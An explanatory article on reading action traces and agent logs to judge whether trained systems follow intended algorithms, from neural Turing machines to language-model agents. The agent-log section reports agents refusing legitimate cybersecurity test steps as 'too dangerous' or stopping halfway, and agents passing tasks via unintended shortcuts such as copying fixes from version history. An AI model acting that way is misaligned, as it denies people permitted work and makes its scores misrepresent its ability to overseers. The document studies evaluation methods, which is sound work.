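# Reading Action Traces by Hand to Check Whether a Learned System Has the Intended Algorithm

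## Controllers, action traces and what it means to implement an algorithm

An action trace is the step-by-step record of what a system observed and did while it solved one instance of a task, such as reversing one string of letters or adding one pair of numbers. Researchers read traces by hand to judge what a trained system has learned. The practice suits any system that works in visible steps, from the small neural networks that moved a reading head along a tape in 2015 to the language-model agents that run commands and edit files in 2026.

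A trained system that gives the right answer every time may have learned the procedure its designers intended, or it may have learned something that has only agreed with that procedure so far. A trace may help to determine which. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with addition. If a person has never added numbers as large as 57, their past sums all fit ordinary addition, but they fit equally well a rule Kripke named "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past sums therefore don't settle whether the person should answer 125 or 5 when adding 68 and 57. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models, concluding that success on a finite set of test cases, even unusual ones, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule that governs the next case.

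### The controller and its interface

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network's outputs on example inputs move closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure; it exists only as parameter values. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This requires the error to change smoothly with the parameters, which it doesn't when the network makes an all-or-nothing choice such as "move left". Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the system try actions, giving it a numerical reward, and making the actions that led to higher reward more probable.

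*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) combines the two methods in a system called the RL-NTM. The system has a controller, which learns and chooses the next action, and an interface, which consists of the tapes the controller acts on. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) describes the same division. The designer picks interfaces to suit the task, and the controller must learn from scratch how they work, including that "right" moves the head right.

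The RL-NTM has three tapes. At every step the controller reads from two of them and acts on all three.

| Tape | What the controller reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Five cells centred on the head | Move the head one cell left or right, or stay |
| Memory | Five cells centred on the head | Move the head in the same way; change the value in the current cell |
| Output | Nothing | Write the next symbol and advance, or wait |

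The controller also receives a list of the actions it took on the previous step. Reinforcement learning trains the head movements and the choice between writing and waiting, while backpropagation trains what goes into the memory and which symbol appears on the output tape. The output head never moves back, so the controller can't change a symbol after writing it. The reward for a written symbol is the logarithm of the probability that the controller gave to the correct symbol. This reward is never above zero, so a controller could avoid every penalty by waiting forever. Zaremba and Sutskever prevented this by forcing a prediction whenever there were only just enough steps left to write the remaining symbols.

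The tasks were copying a string, reversing it, repeating it two or three times, and removing the duplicates from a string in which every symbol appeared three times. Training worked only with a curriculum that started from short strings. A standard recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) learned to copy and to remove duplicates. The other tasks needed a modified controller with a built-in route for copying symbols from the input to the memory and the output. The RL-NTM is now of historical interest, but its runs are short enough for a person to read in full.

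The interface affects how hard a task is and limits which algorithms a controller can use. In one variant of the reversal task, the input head could only move forward, so the controller had to store the whole string in memory before it wrote anything. Zaremba and Sutskever remark that a claim such as "this model solves addition" is hard to assess because the way the digits arrive determines how difficult the task is. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) compares three interfaces for sorting a list of *n* items. All three allow correct sorting, but the resulting algorithms take time proportional to *n*³, *n*² and *n* log *n*. If a controller can change the list only by swapping two neighbours, the average number of swaps must grow at least in proportion to *n*², because each swap corrects at most one out-of-order pair and a random list has about *n*²/4 such pairs.

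### What an action trace contains

Write *x* for the input, *o*ₜ for what the controller observes at step *t*, and *a*ₜ for the action it then takes. The action trace of a run of *n* steps is the sequence

τ(*x*) = (*o*₁, *a*₁), (*o*₂, *a*₂), …, (*o*ₙ, *a*ₙ).

In one observation-action pair from a reversal run, the head might read B and the controller might move right and write nothing. The controller also has an internal state *h*ₜ, a list of numbers that the trace does not include. The network computes *h*ₜ from the previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ and the new observation *o*ₜ, then computes the action *a*ₜ from *h*ₜ.

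This omission matters more when the controller does more of the work internally. Zaremba and Sutskever also tried their system on sorting, and it performed reasonably well. However, they report that it had learned an "ad-hoc algorithm" and relied excessively on the controller's own memory. In a run like that, the trace leaves out much of the sorting. A controller with no internal state would have to do everything through the interface, so its trace would miss very little.

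The RL-NTM's controller picks its actions at random from probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same input can differ, and the observations do not always reveal which action it took. The record therefore has to include the actions themselves. The memory cells hold real numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The traces in the RL-NTM paper, which include solved tasks and one failure, mark only the position of the memory head.

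### Three senses of "the same algorithm"

The intended algorithm is the procedure the designer had in mind as the solution. To say that a controller "has learned" it can mean any of three things:

- **Output agreement.** On every valid input, the controller's final output is the one the intended algorithm would give.
- **Action agreement.** On every valid input, the controller's trace is identical to the reference trace, the one the intended algorithm would produce on the same interface.
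- **Procedural agreement.** The controller's internal states translate into the states of the intended algorithm. From matching states, any observation leads both to the same action and to matching states again. This has to hold even for observations that never come up in an ordinary run.

Procedural agreement guarantees action agreement, and action agreement guarantees output agreement because the actions determine the output, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

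A list of three numbers is enough to show it. Let the valid inputs be the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. The head covers two neighbouring cells, at first the left pair, and the controller reads the two numbers under it. It can swap them, move the head to the other pair, or stop. The intended algorithm is bubble sort: visit the left pair, the right pair and the left pair again, swap whenever the larger number is on the left, and stop after the last visit. Another controller, "right-first", applies the same swapping rule but visits the right pair, the left pair and the right pair again. Both sort all six orderings. On the list 3 1 2 they produce these traces:

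| Step | Bubble sort reads | Bubble sort does | Right-first reads | Right-first does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 | swap | 3 1 | move |
| 2 | 1 3 | move | 1 2 | move |
| 3 | 3 2 | swap | 3 1 | swap |
| 4 | 2 3 | move | 1 3 | move |
| 5 | 1 2 | stop | 3 2 | swap |
| 6 | | | 2 3 | stop |

Right-first has output agreement with bubble sort but not action agreement. A "playback" controller first observes 3 1 and infers that the hidden number must be 2. It then computes every action that bubble sort would take, stores them, and plays them back without using anything it reads afterwards. Its trace matches the bubble-sort columns line for line, and the same holds for the other five orderings, so it has action agreement without procedural agreement. If someone exchanged two numbers halfway through the run, bubble sort would respond to the change, while playback would continue with its stored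 actions. No trace from an undisturbed run on a valid list can distinguish the two.

The gap between output and actions also appears in current models. Barman and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for column addition and asked it to write out the state after every step. On 100 problems with five-digit numbers, it got 90 sums right, but the written sequence of states was correct in only 24 of those. The model did not reach the other 66 correct answers by faithfully following the rule, which is not evident from the score alone.

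Some researchers have tried to train networks on an algorithm's steps as well as its result. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) supplies "hints", which record an algorithm's intermediate states. For bubble sort, as *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) explains, a hint holds the current order of the items and the two positions to compare next. Even with hints, a sorted output is not good evidence that the network follows the intended procedure. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) makes this point about a network trained on insertion-sort hints, and tests it by decoding an answer from every intermediate step on 64 sequences. If the sorted answer could be decoded long before insertion sort could have produced it, that would suggest the network used a different method.

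Procedural agreement is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because the evidence is hard to get. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. All were more than 96 per cent accurate, but they used six different procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each network used because they had built it in. With a trained network, the investigator has to infer the procedure, and there may not be a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that several different algorithms fitted the same network.

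Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) also argue, in *When are two algorithms the same?*, that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a version that subtracts repeatedly and a version that divides. The two go through different states, but most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm". Blass's way of sorting exam papers is a stronger example. He splits the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, then merges the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if there is only one stack. The stack size can be changed gradually from one extreme to the other, and no single step looks like a change of algorithm.

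They conclude that whether two programs are the same depends on the purpose. A programmer short of memory will count two programs as different when a mathematician who needs only the underlying idea will not. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, formally defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same, but concedes that what counts as essential is subjective. Someone who inspects a learned system usually wants to know what it will do on untried inputs. For that purpose, a difference in stack size may be harmless, while a difference like the one between bubble sort and playback could matter a great deal.

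### Intended and correct

A correct solution is any procedure that gives the right result on every valid input, whether or not it is the intended one. Right-first is a correct solution, but an inspector who compares its trace with the bubble-sort reference will find a mismatch at the first step and may reject the controller.

The philosophy of computing has a standard distinction between a specification, which fixes what a system must do, and an algorithm, which is one way of doing it (*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many equally valid algorithms can satisfy the same specification, and correctness is judged against the specification. On this view, the algorithm the designer intended has no more authority than any other that satisfies the specification.

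The intended algorithm may not even be acceptable. Suppose the designer believes that two visits are enough, the left pair and then the right pair. That procedure sorts 3 1 2 and three of the other orderings, but it turns both 2 3 1 and 3 2 1 into 2 1 3. A controller that learned it perfectly would have full procedural agreement with the intended algorithm and still be wrong on two of the six inputs. Comparison with a reference trace directly checks only whether the controller follows the intended algorithm, not whether it sorts correctly.

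### Why test scores left researchers unsatisfied

Most machine learning aims for a low error rate on new examples similar to the training data. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) explains why this seemed insufficient for simple algorithms. Addition has a definite answer for every pair of numbers, so a good learner should arrive at a "true" algorithm that works on all of them, including pairs that hardly ever appear in training.

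The Neural GPU shows that a system can score well on tests without having learned the intended algorithm. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever developed this network in 2015, and it applies the same layers to its whole input repeatedly. Trained versions added more than 99 per cent of random test numbers correctly at lengths far beyond those in training, but they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places. The chance that a carry travels *k* places in random binary numbers is 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 places is about one in a million, so random tests almost never contain such a case. One model trained on decimal multiplication failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when long rows of zeros preceded them.

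Zaremba and colleagues found a related failure in controllers that reversed strings. The correct rule is to move right until the end marker and then turn back. Controllers with a large internal memory, trained on strings of up to ten symbols, learned to expect the turn within ten steps. They passed every test at the training lengths and failed completely on longer strings. On a short string, a controller that has also learned to count can produce the same output, and even the same actions, as one that only turns at the marker, and the difference appears only when the string is longer than the learned count.

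## How an action trace is read by hand

A reader who only checks that a short run looks sensible will accept the counting controller as readily as the one that turns at the end marker. Researchers seldom write down how they read traces, but published readings rely on much the same checks. Arranged in order, the checks make a procedure of seven steps:

1. State what any solution must do, given what the interface allows.
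2. Write the reference trace for the chosen input.
3. Align the observed trace with the reference trace. An observed run may contain extra steps, so it is better to match events, such as the first symbol written, than step numbers.
4. Divide the trace into phases and state what each phase accomplishes.
5. Check that each action depends only on information the system has by then.
6. Repeat on longer and odder inputs.
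7. List every action that remains unexplained.

Step 1 comes before the reference trace because a reference trace describes only one solution, and a run that departs from it may still be correct, as right-first was. But if a run lacks something every solution needs, it is either wrong or does that part of the work somewhere the trace doesn't record.

### Reversing a string without going back

The forward-only variant of the reversal task, which Zaremba and Sutskever call ForwardReverse, illustrates the procedure. In this example, the controller must turn the string PLAN into NALP. We assume for now that each head reads only the cell it is on and that an end marker follows the string.

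The first symbol the controller has to write is N, the last one on the tape. By the time its head reaches N in the fourth cell, it can't go back to read P, L and A, so the system must have stored them. The strings PLAN and CLAN show why this is necessary. They are identical after the first cell, so if the memory tape and the controller's internal state were also the same once the head had passed that cell, the controller would have the same chance of ending with P for both strings. It would therefore get at least one of them wrong some of the time. The same argument applies to any two different beginnings, so with 30 possible symbols, the system needs a different stored record for each of the 27,000 possible sequences of the first three symbols.

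Computer scientists have studied the same constraint for streams of data. *Unidirectional Input/Output Streaming Complexity of Reversal and Sorting* (2013) cites a result that algorithms making *p* passes over *n* items need memory at least proportional to *n*/*p* if they can't leave part of their output for a later pass. ForwardReverse allows only one pass, so the memory has to grow with the string.

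The intended algorithm puts each symbol in its own memory cell and then goes back through the memory. This is its reference trace on PLAN:

| Step | Input position | Memory position | Memory action | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (P) | 1 (empty) | store P, move right | none |
| 2 | 2 (L) | 2 (empty) | store L, move right | none |
| 3 | 3 (A) | 3 (empty) | store A, move right | none |
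| 4 | 4 (N) | 4 (empty) | store N, move right | none |
| 5 | 5 (end marker) | 5 (empty) | move left | none |
| 6 | 5 (end marker) | 4 (N) | move left | N |
| 7 | 5 (end marker) | 3 (A) | move left | A |
| 8 | 5 (end marker) | 2 (L) | move left | L |
| 9 | 5 (end marker) | 1 (P) | stay | P |

The trace has a storing phase (steps 1 to 4), a turn (step 5) and a retrieval phase (steps 6 to 9). The turn is needed because the controller does not read the end marker until step 5, so at step 4 it cannot detect that N is the last symbol. If it could, it could leave the memory head on cell 4 after storing N and start writing one step earlier. A run without the turn would suggest that the controller had learned to treat the fourth symbol as the last, or that its head could read further than the reader assumed.

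The real RL-NTM's head sees five cells at once, so the controller can see the end marker before reaching it and has a legitimate reason to skip the turn. The wider view also undermines the argument about storage, because from the third cell the controller sees all of PLAN and could write NALP without storing anything. A four-symbol test would therefore reveal little about whether the real system needs its memory. A string of *n* symbols leaves at least *n* − 5 to store, or at least ten for the longest strings Zaremba and Sutskever used, which had 15 symbols.

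Zaremba and Sutskever print a successful run on the 15-symbol string WE3GLPA67CR68FY. They report that the system wrote the input into its external memory and then used the memory to produce the reversed string. Ten symbols from a set of 30 amount to about 49 bits, which the controller might be able to hold in its internal state, so the need to store ten symbols does not by itself establish that the system used the external memory. The movement of the memory head helps show where the symbols were stored. In the reference trace for PLAN, whenever the controller outputs a symbol, the memory head is on the cell where the controller stored it. This takes eight moves, each left, right or stay, and a head that moved at random would follow that path about once in 6,600 runs. Longer strings give stronger evidence that the system used the external memory, because the amount to store increases while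 the size of the internal state remains the same.

The step at which writing starts is not always evidence that the controller has detected the end of the string. The system had 30 steps for this task, so on a 15-symbol string the forced-prediction rule starts the writing about halfway through either way. On PLAN, the rule would not apply until the last four steps, so a controller that began writing at step 6 would have done so without being forced.

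Two other features of the printed runs need explaining. One run is jittery, and Zaremba and Sutskever obtained a smoother one by training for longer. The memory head also wraps around, so when it leaves one end of the tape it reappears at the other. A reader who didn't know this would mistake an ordinary move for an inexplicable jump.

In the unrestricted Reverse task, the input head can move both ways, so the controller no longer needs the memory. On PLAN, the head can visit cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a symbol written at each of the last four stops. This gives the same symbols at the same steps as in the table. *Register transducers are marble transducers* (2020) uses the same method to introduce two-way transducers, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and a head that moves in both directions. They can reverse a word of any length by going to the right-hand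 end and copying out the letters on the way back. Zaremba and Sutskever's printed Reverse run also leaves the external memory unused.

A motionless or wandering memory head doesn't indicate a problem in the Reverse task, but in ForwardReverse on a long string it would suggest that the controller was either about to fail or holding the string internally. An example of such a failure is a RepeatCopy run in which the memory head wandered while the input head could only move forward.

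### Phases, jumps and longer inputs

In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka had already used memory traces to work out what the RL-NTM's predecessor had learned. That network's heads can spread their attention over many memory locations at once, but after training on a copying task they focused sharply on one location at a time, which made the trace easy to follow. As the input arrived, the network wrote each item to the next location. It then returned to the first location and read the items back in order. Graves and colleagues wrote this procedure as a dozen lines of pseudocode and remarked that a human programmer would do the task in essentially the same way.

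The network was trained on sequences of up to 20 items and copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it output one item twice, which pushed every later item back by one place. Nothing in the pseudocode would make it repeat an item. The pseudocode summarizes the shorter runs well, but the network carried it out imperfectly on the longer one.

A more recent reading of the same type shows why step 1 matters. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) describes a network that decides whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. One head writes the incoming symbols to consecutive locations, and another later reads those locations in the same order. The paper suggests the network solves the task by storing the sequence and then re-reading it. That may be right, but the task only requires storing a single bit and flipping it whenever a one arrives. The same two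 phases would be much stronger evidence in ForwardReverse, where every solution has to store the string.

Graves and colleagues also had to explain an action that seemed to rely on information the network didn't have. The network saw a list of items separated by markers, then saw one item again and had to output the item that had followed it. In one run, the read head went directly to the correct answer without searching the list. The read head's movements alone couldn't explain this, but the network's earlier writes could. At each marker, the network had stored a compressed summary of the item before it. When it saw an item again, it computed the same kind of summary, found the match in memory and moved one place along.

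Step 6 can also reveal what kind of fault a controller has. *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016) describes a network whose memory is a flat plane, on which the controller places items and moves its heads in steps of any length and direction. After training on reversal, the network wrote its items along a straight line and read them back along it in the opposite direction. It made no errors on a 128-symbol string. On a 300-symbol string, the path of the reads bent sharply away near the end, and almost every symbol from there on was wrong. The sudden bend suggested that the controller had started to stray from the procedure itself. When the network doubled long numbers, by contrast, a slight difference in angle between the two lines built up gradually. Accuracy scores would not have distinguished these faults, because both produce wrong symbols.

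### When the work stays inside the controller

Zaremba and Sutskever print no trace to support their remark that the sorting system used an ad hoc method and relied on the controller's own memory. A trace could give only indirect evidence that a controller was using its own memory.

One sign that a controller is storing items internally is that it uses too little external memory for the task. *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Sequential-Access Data Compression* (2009) recounts Munro and Paterson's 1980 proof that sorting *n* items in *p* passes over a tape takes a number of memory locations proportional to *n*/*p*. Suppose a controller sorts lists of 10, 20 and 40 items, always in two passes over the input and with at most two memory cells. The storage it needs must roughly quadruple from the shortest list to the longest, and the tape doesn't account for the increase. This isn't conclusive,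 because a cell in the RL-NTM holds a vector of real numbers and could contain more than one item. Still, if the controller kept succeeding this way on ever longer lists, that would be hard to explain without a large internal store. If its accuracy collapsed at a certain length, that would be consistent with the store having filled up.

Another sign is a mismatch between the order of reading and the order of writing. *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* gives an example from a task where the network had to swap the two symbols in each neighbouring pair, turning 1 2 3 4 into 2 1 4 3. The read head moved in a straight line and read the symbols in their original order, instead of zigzagging as one would expect, so the swapping had to happen inside the controller. Closer inspection showed that the controller read a pair ahead, kept both symbols and output them in reverse order.

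Neither sign would show that the method was ad hoc. To show that, a reader would need to compare traces from many lists and look for phases that change from one list to the next without following any rule. A reader who finds no rule may still have missed one.

Graves and colleagues trained their network to sort 20 items by priority number and output the top 16. From the memory trace, they guessed that the network used an item's priority to decide where to write it. They fitted a linear formula from priorities to locations, and its predictions closely matched the actual locations. After writing the items, the network read the locations in order. The controller still computed each location internally, but a person could check the sorted list in memory.

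A trace therefore reveals most when the interface makes the system work through visible actions and allows few ways to succeed. ForwardReverse on long strings meets both conditions. Designers can sometimes make a trace more revealing by choosing a controller with no internal state, but Graves and colleagues note that such a controller can combine only as many stored items per step as it has read heads.

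Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) starts from the fact that a standard language model can do only so many calculations in sequence before it has to produce more text. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. Any longer computation has to pass through the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a related measure, states that a standard model's depth is proportional to its number of layers. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, responding to concerns about the architecture of the company's Astra model, said the computational depth of the company's frontier models was within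 a factor of two of GPT-4's. The limit serves the same purpose as the forward-only head in ForwardReverse, but it lets a model do much more computation without showing it.

### Reading the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads its instructions, issues a command through a tool, receives the result and continues until it submits an answer. Its action trace is usually called a log or transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into the inputs, the loop of model text and tool results, and the final submission with its grade. They argue that a score cannot replace the log. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the problem or copied the repair from the project's version history. To find out how scores mislead, they first read hundreds of logs from public tests closely.

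AI companies read logs too. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic says it does not take a test score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. When an agent fails, the transcript can show whether it made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give the most detailed instructions. They consider it essential to read raw transcripts, but don't think this is enough to support a general claim. They advise reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. Successful runs with suspiciously few steps deserve attention because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. They also suggest asking a language model to find the point where the agent left the standard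 solution, which closely resembles aligning a trace with a reference.

In their own example, the researchers saw unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity puzzles. They read samples from low-scoring runs and found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few cases but missed others because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers might have taken the low scores for a lack of skill if they had not read the samples, but they still needed a better automatic search to tell how often the refusals happened.

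Kirgis and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-Bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, were faulty. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They then used language models to compare the logs with the expected answers, and checked each task by hand. In nine of the faulty tasks, the expected actions conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent. In another eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could pass five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Some increase was inevitable because the search had started from tasks with very low pass rates. But the two averages imply that agents reliably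 passed fewer than 2 per cent of the faulty tasks, so these tasks measured almost nothing about the agents.

The logs are hard to read by hand because they are so long. Britain's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its tests, each dozens of pages long, which is more than 150,000 pages even at 24 pages each. Kirgis and colleagues describe runs with thousands of steps and logs of a million tokens (words or parts of words). According to Anthropic's guide, reviewers also get tired, notice different things from one another, and cover the material unevenly.

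Even a patient reader would struggle to apply the seven steps in full to the trace of an agent with a command line. The RL-NTM could make only a few moves, so a reader can work out what every solution to ForwardReverse must do. An agent with a command line can do almost anything a programmer can, so step 1 often establishes little more than that the final result must be right. A reference solution is only one of many, and Anthropic warns against graders that require a fixed sequence of tool calls. It is also harder to check what information the agent had at each point. Its instructions may come from the test, the software around the model and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues note that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. Some agents also hand work to sub-agents that run at the same time, so there is no single sequence to align.

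Most teams therefore have language models read the bulk of the logs, which means someone has to evaluate the models' reading. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a given text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still read logs well. This is plausible for behaviour someone has already described, such as deleting a database, but less convincing for behaviour nobody has thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues also found that automatic readers sometimes report things that are not in the log. They recommend making the model cite the passage it relies on and having people label a sample of logs without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample should include logs in which the model found nothing, so that people can discover what it missed.

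## What a limited number of traces can establish

An inspector can read a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred traces by hand, but a task such as reversing strings has infinitely many valid inputs. Whether the traces support a conclusion about the remaining inputs depends on which wrong procedures would have produced different traces. The controllers that Zaremba and colleagues trained to reverse strings are a simple example, because the wrong procedure is almost as easy to write down as the right one.

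### Two automata that reverse short strings

An automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does and which state it enters next. If the string ends with a marker, r, an automaton needs only two states to reverse a string of any length:

| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | a letter | move right, write nothing | Outward |
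| Outward | r | move left, write nothing | Return |
| Return | a letter | write the letter, move left | Return |

The run ends once the automaton has written the string's first letter.

Zaremba and colleagues contrast this with an automaton that reverses short strings but depends on their length. One way to build such an automaton is to have it count the letters it passes and turn back at r or after ten letters, whichever comes first. It needs eleven outward states, one for each count from 0 to 10, and one return state. On a string of ten letters or fewer, the count never runs out before the head reaches r, so both automata take the same actions at every step. They part on the twelve-letter string ABCDEFGHIJKL:

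| Step | Two-state automaton | Counting automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | reads A to J, moves right | reads A to J, moves right |
| 11 | reads K, moves right | reads K, moves left |
| 12 | reads L, moves right | reads J, writes J, moves left |
| 13 | reads r, moves left | reads I, writes I, moves left |
| 14 | reads L, writes L, moves left | reads H, writes H, moves left |

The counting automaton writes JIHGFEDCBA but never K or L. With an alphabet of ten letters, there are about 11 billion strings of one to ten letters, and an inspector who read the traces for all of them would still have no reason to prefer one automaton to the other. A single trace on an eleven-letter string distinguishes them, but it would not expose a controller that counted to 50, and the inspector doesn't know in advance where a count might stop.

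### What the trained controllers learned

Zaremba and colleagues compared a feed-forward controller, which keeps no internal state between steps, with two recurrent controllers, an LSTM and a GRU. In one set of experiments they supplied the correct actions during training, so the controller only had to learn which symbols to write. The feed-forward controller then reversed strings perfectly in tests of up to 20,000 steps. The recurrent controllers were still prone to length-dependent solutions, which suggests that their memory caused this, rather than the difficulty of finding good actions by trial and error.

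The results were similar when the controllers had to find the actions themselves. Zaremba and colleagues counted the task as solved if a controller reversed 50 test strings of 100 symbols without a mistake. No run with a GRU met this standard under any training setting. The feed-forward controller also failed with standard reinforcement learning, but it succeeded in all ten runs with two improvements to the method, and in nine of ten with a third added.

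The network has no memory and reads the same letters on the way out and on the way back, so to reverse a string it must have had some other cue for which way to move. That cue was presumably its own previous action, which the RL-NTM's controller also received. The previous action would be enough to separate the outward and return states, but not to count.

Zaremba and colleagues also looked inside the controllers. They took controllers trained on strings of at most ten symbols and ran them on a much longer one, of 35 symbols according to the paper's text and 20 according to a table caption. For every pair of steps *i* and *j*, they calculated how similar the internal states *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ were:

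*A*ᵢⱼ = ⟨*h*ᵢ − *E*, *h*ⱼ − *E*⟩ / σ²

Here *E* is the average state over the run, σ² is the average squared distance from it, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers vary in the same way. A controller that follows the two-state automaton should have one state on the way out and another on the way back, so a plot of *A* should contain two solid blocks. The feed-forward controller's plot showed both blocks, but they were only loosely visible for LSTMs with 200 and 400 units, and the states within each phase became less alike as the controllers got larger.

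The confidence of each action showed a similar pattern. In the larger controllers, confidence in moving left started high and fell as the head moved along the string, which Zaremba and colleagues attribute to the learned expectation of a turn within ten steps. The feed-forward controller showed no such change.

These measurements are useful because a plain action trace would not include them. But a state that changes during a phase doesn't necessarily mean the network is counting. A recurrent network might store the last letter it read, for example, which would make its states less alike without affecting where it turns. The failures on longer strings are stronger evidence that the controllers had learned the wrong automaton, and the internal measurements help explain those failures.

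### How many random traces are enough

Suppose that a fraction *p* of inputs would expose a flaw and that an inspector picks *n* inputs at random. Each one misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that they all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the probability *p* that a trace shows the flaw is 0.01, an inspector who reads 50 traces will miss the flaw about 60 per cent of the time, and needs 299 traces for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For small *p*, a 95 per cent chance requires roughly 3/*p* traces.

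| Share of inputs that expose the flaw | Chance that 50 traces all miss it | Traces needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | about 3 million |

By the same formula, an inspector who finds no fault in 50 random traces can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the flaw affects less than about 5.8 per cent of inputs.

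That figure applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. For the counting automaton, *p* is zero on strings of up to ten letters, so no number of traces from those strings would reveal the flaw. The formula also assumes that the inspector notices the flaw whenever a trace contains it. An inspector who overlooks half of the faulty traces needs to read 598 traces instead of 299 when *p* is 0.01.

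A trace can reveal a flaw that the output doesn't show, which raises *p*, the chance that a single problem exposes a fault. In Barman and colleagues' test of column addition, 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, and another 66 were correct but had faulty steps. At those rates, someone checking only the answers would need 29 problems for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault, while someone checking the steps would need three.

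A long trace also tests more steps than a short one. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments on multiplying a long number by a single digit, all ten runs of the fully improved method met the standard for solving the task at 100 digits, but none did at 1,000. A fault that gets worse with length is a more likely explanation than a small, constant chance of error at each digit. If the chance of error were constant and both tests used the same number of examples, a controller's chance of passing the longer test would be its chance of passing the shorter one raised to the tenth power. Ten passes at 100 digits and ten failures at 1,000 would then happen less than 4 per cent of the time, whatever the error rate. Traces could help to check this, since constant errors would be scattered through the run, while a length-related fault would appear mainly towards the end.

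### Flaws that random inputs almost never expose

The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries is an example of a flaw with a very small *p*. A carry starts in a column where both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and passes through each further column with probability 1/2. In two random 100-bit numbers, a carry could start in about 80 columns and still have 20 more to pass through. About one random pair in 50,000 contains a carry that long, so a tester would need nearly 160,000 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

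An input that is rare among random numbers may be common in practice. For example, computers usually represent −1 as a row of ones, so adding 1 to it carries through every column.

Price and colleagues tried to remove the flaw by including long carries in the 20-digit training examples. The trained models usually handled a carry of length 20 but not one of length 30. The researchers then trained a decimal addition model 1,121 times from different random starting points and measured how long a carry had to be before the model failed more than half the time. The limit was between seven and nine digits for 94 per cent of the models and at least 33 for another 5.5 per cent, with the best reaching 112. A random pair of 100-digit decimal numbers contains a carry through nine further columns about once in 25 million cases, so random sums would hardly ever distinguish the best model from an ordinary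 one.

Price and colleagues found these failures from the model's outputs. The Neural GPU doesn't choose separate actions, so it leaves no action trace like that of a tape-moving controller. They knew what makes arithmetic hard, so they built sums with long carries and checked the answers. For multiplication, they used pairs of numbers whose product was a 1 followed by 100 zeros, or one less than that. When single digits were padded with many leading zeros, different models failed on different pairs, so averaging several models would remove those errors. Every model failed on long carries, however.

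Reading traces of random sums would have been no better, because a trace without a long carry contains no direct evidence of how the system handles one. An inspector could draw a stronger conclusion about a controller that processes columns one at a time and is known to have only two internal states, "carry" and "no carry". A single sum of two 200-digit numbers can include all 200 combinations of two decimal digits and an incoming carry, with each column's outgoing carry affecting the next digit. If the controller gets every column right, it will add numbers of any length correctly, including those with long carries. The inspector could not conclude this without knowing that the controller has only two states.

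### Why the number of states matters

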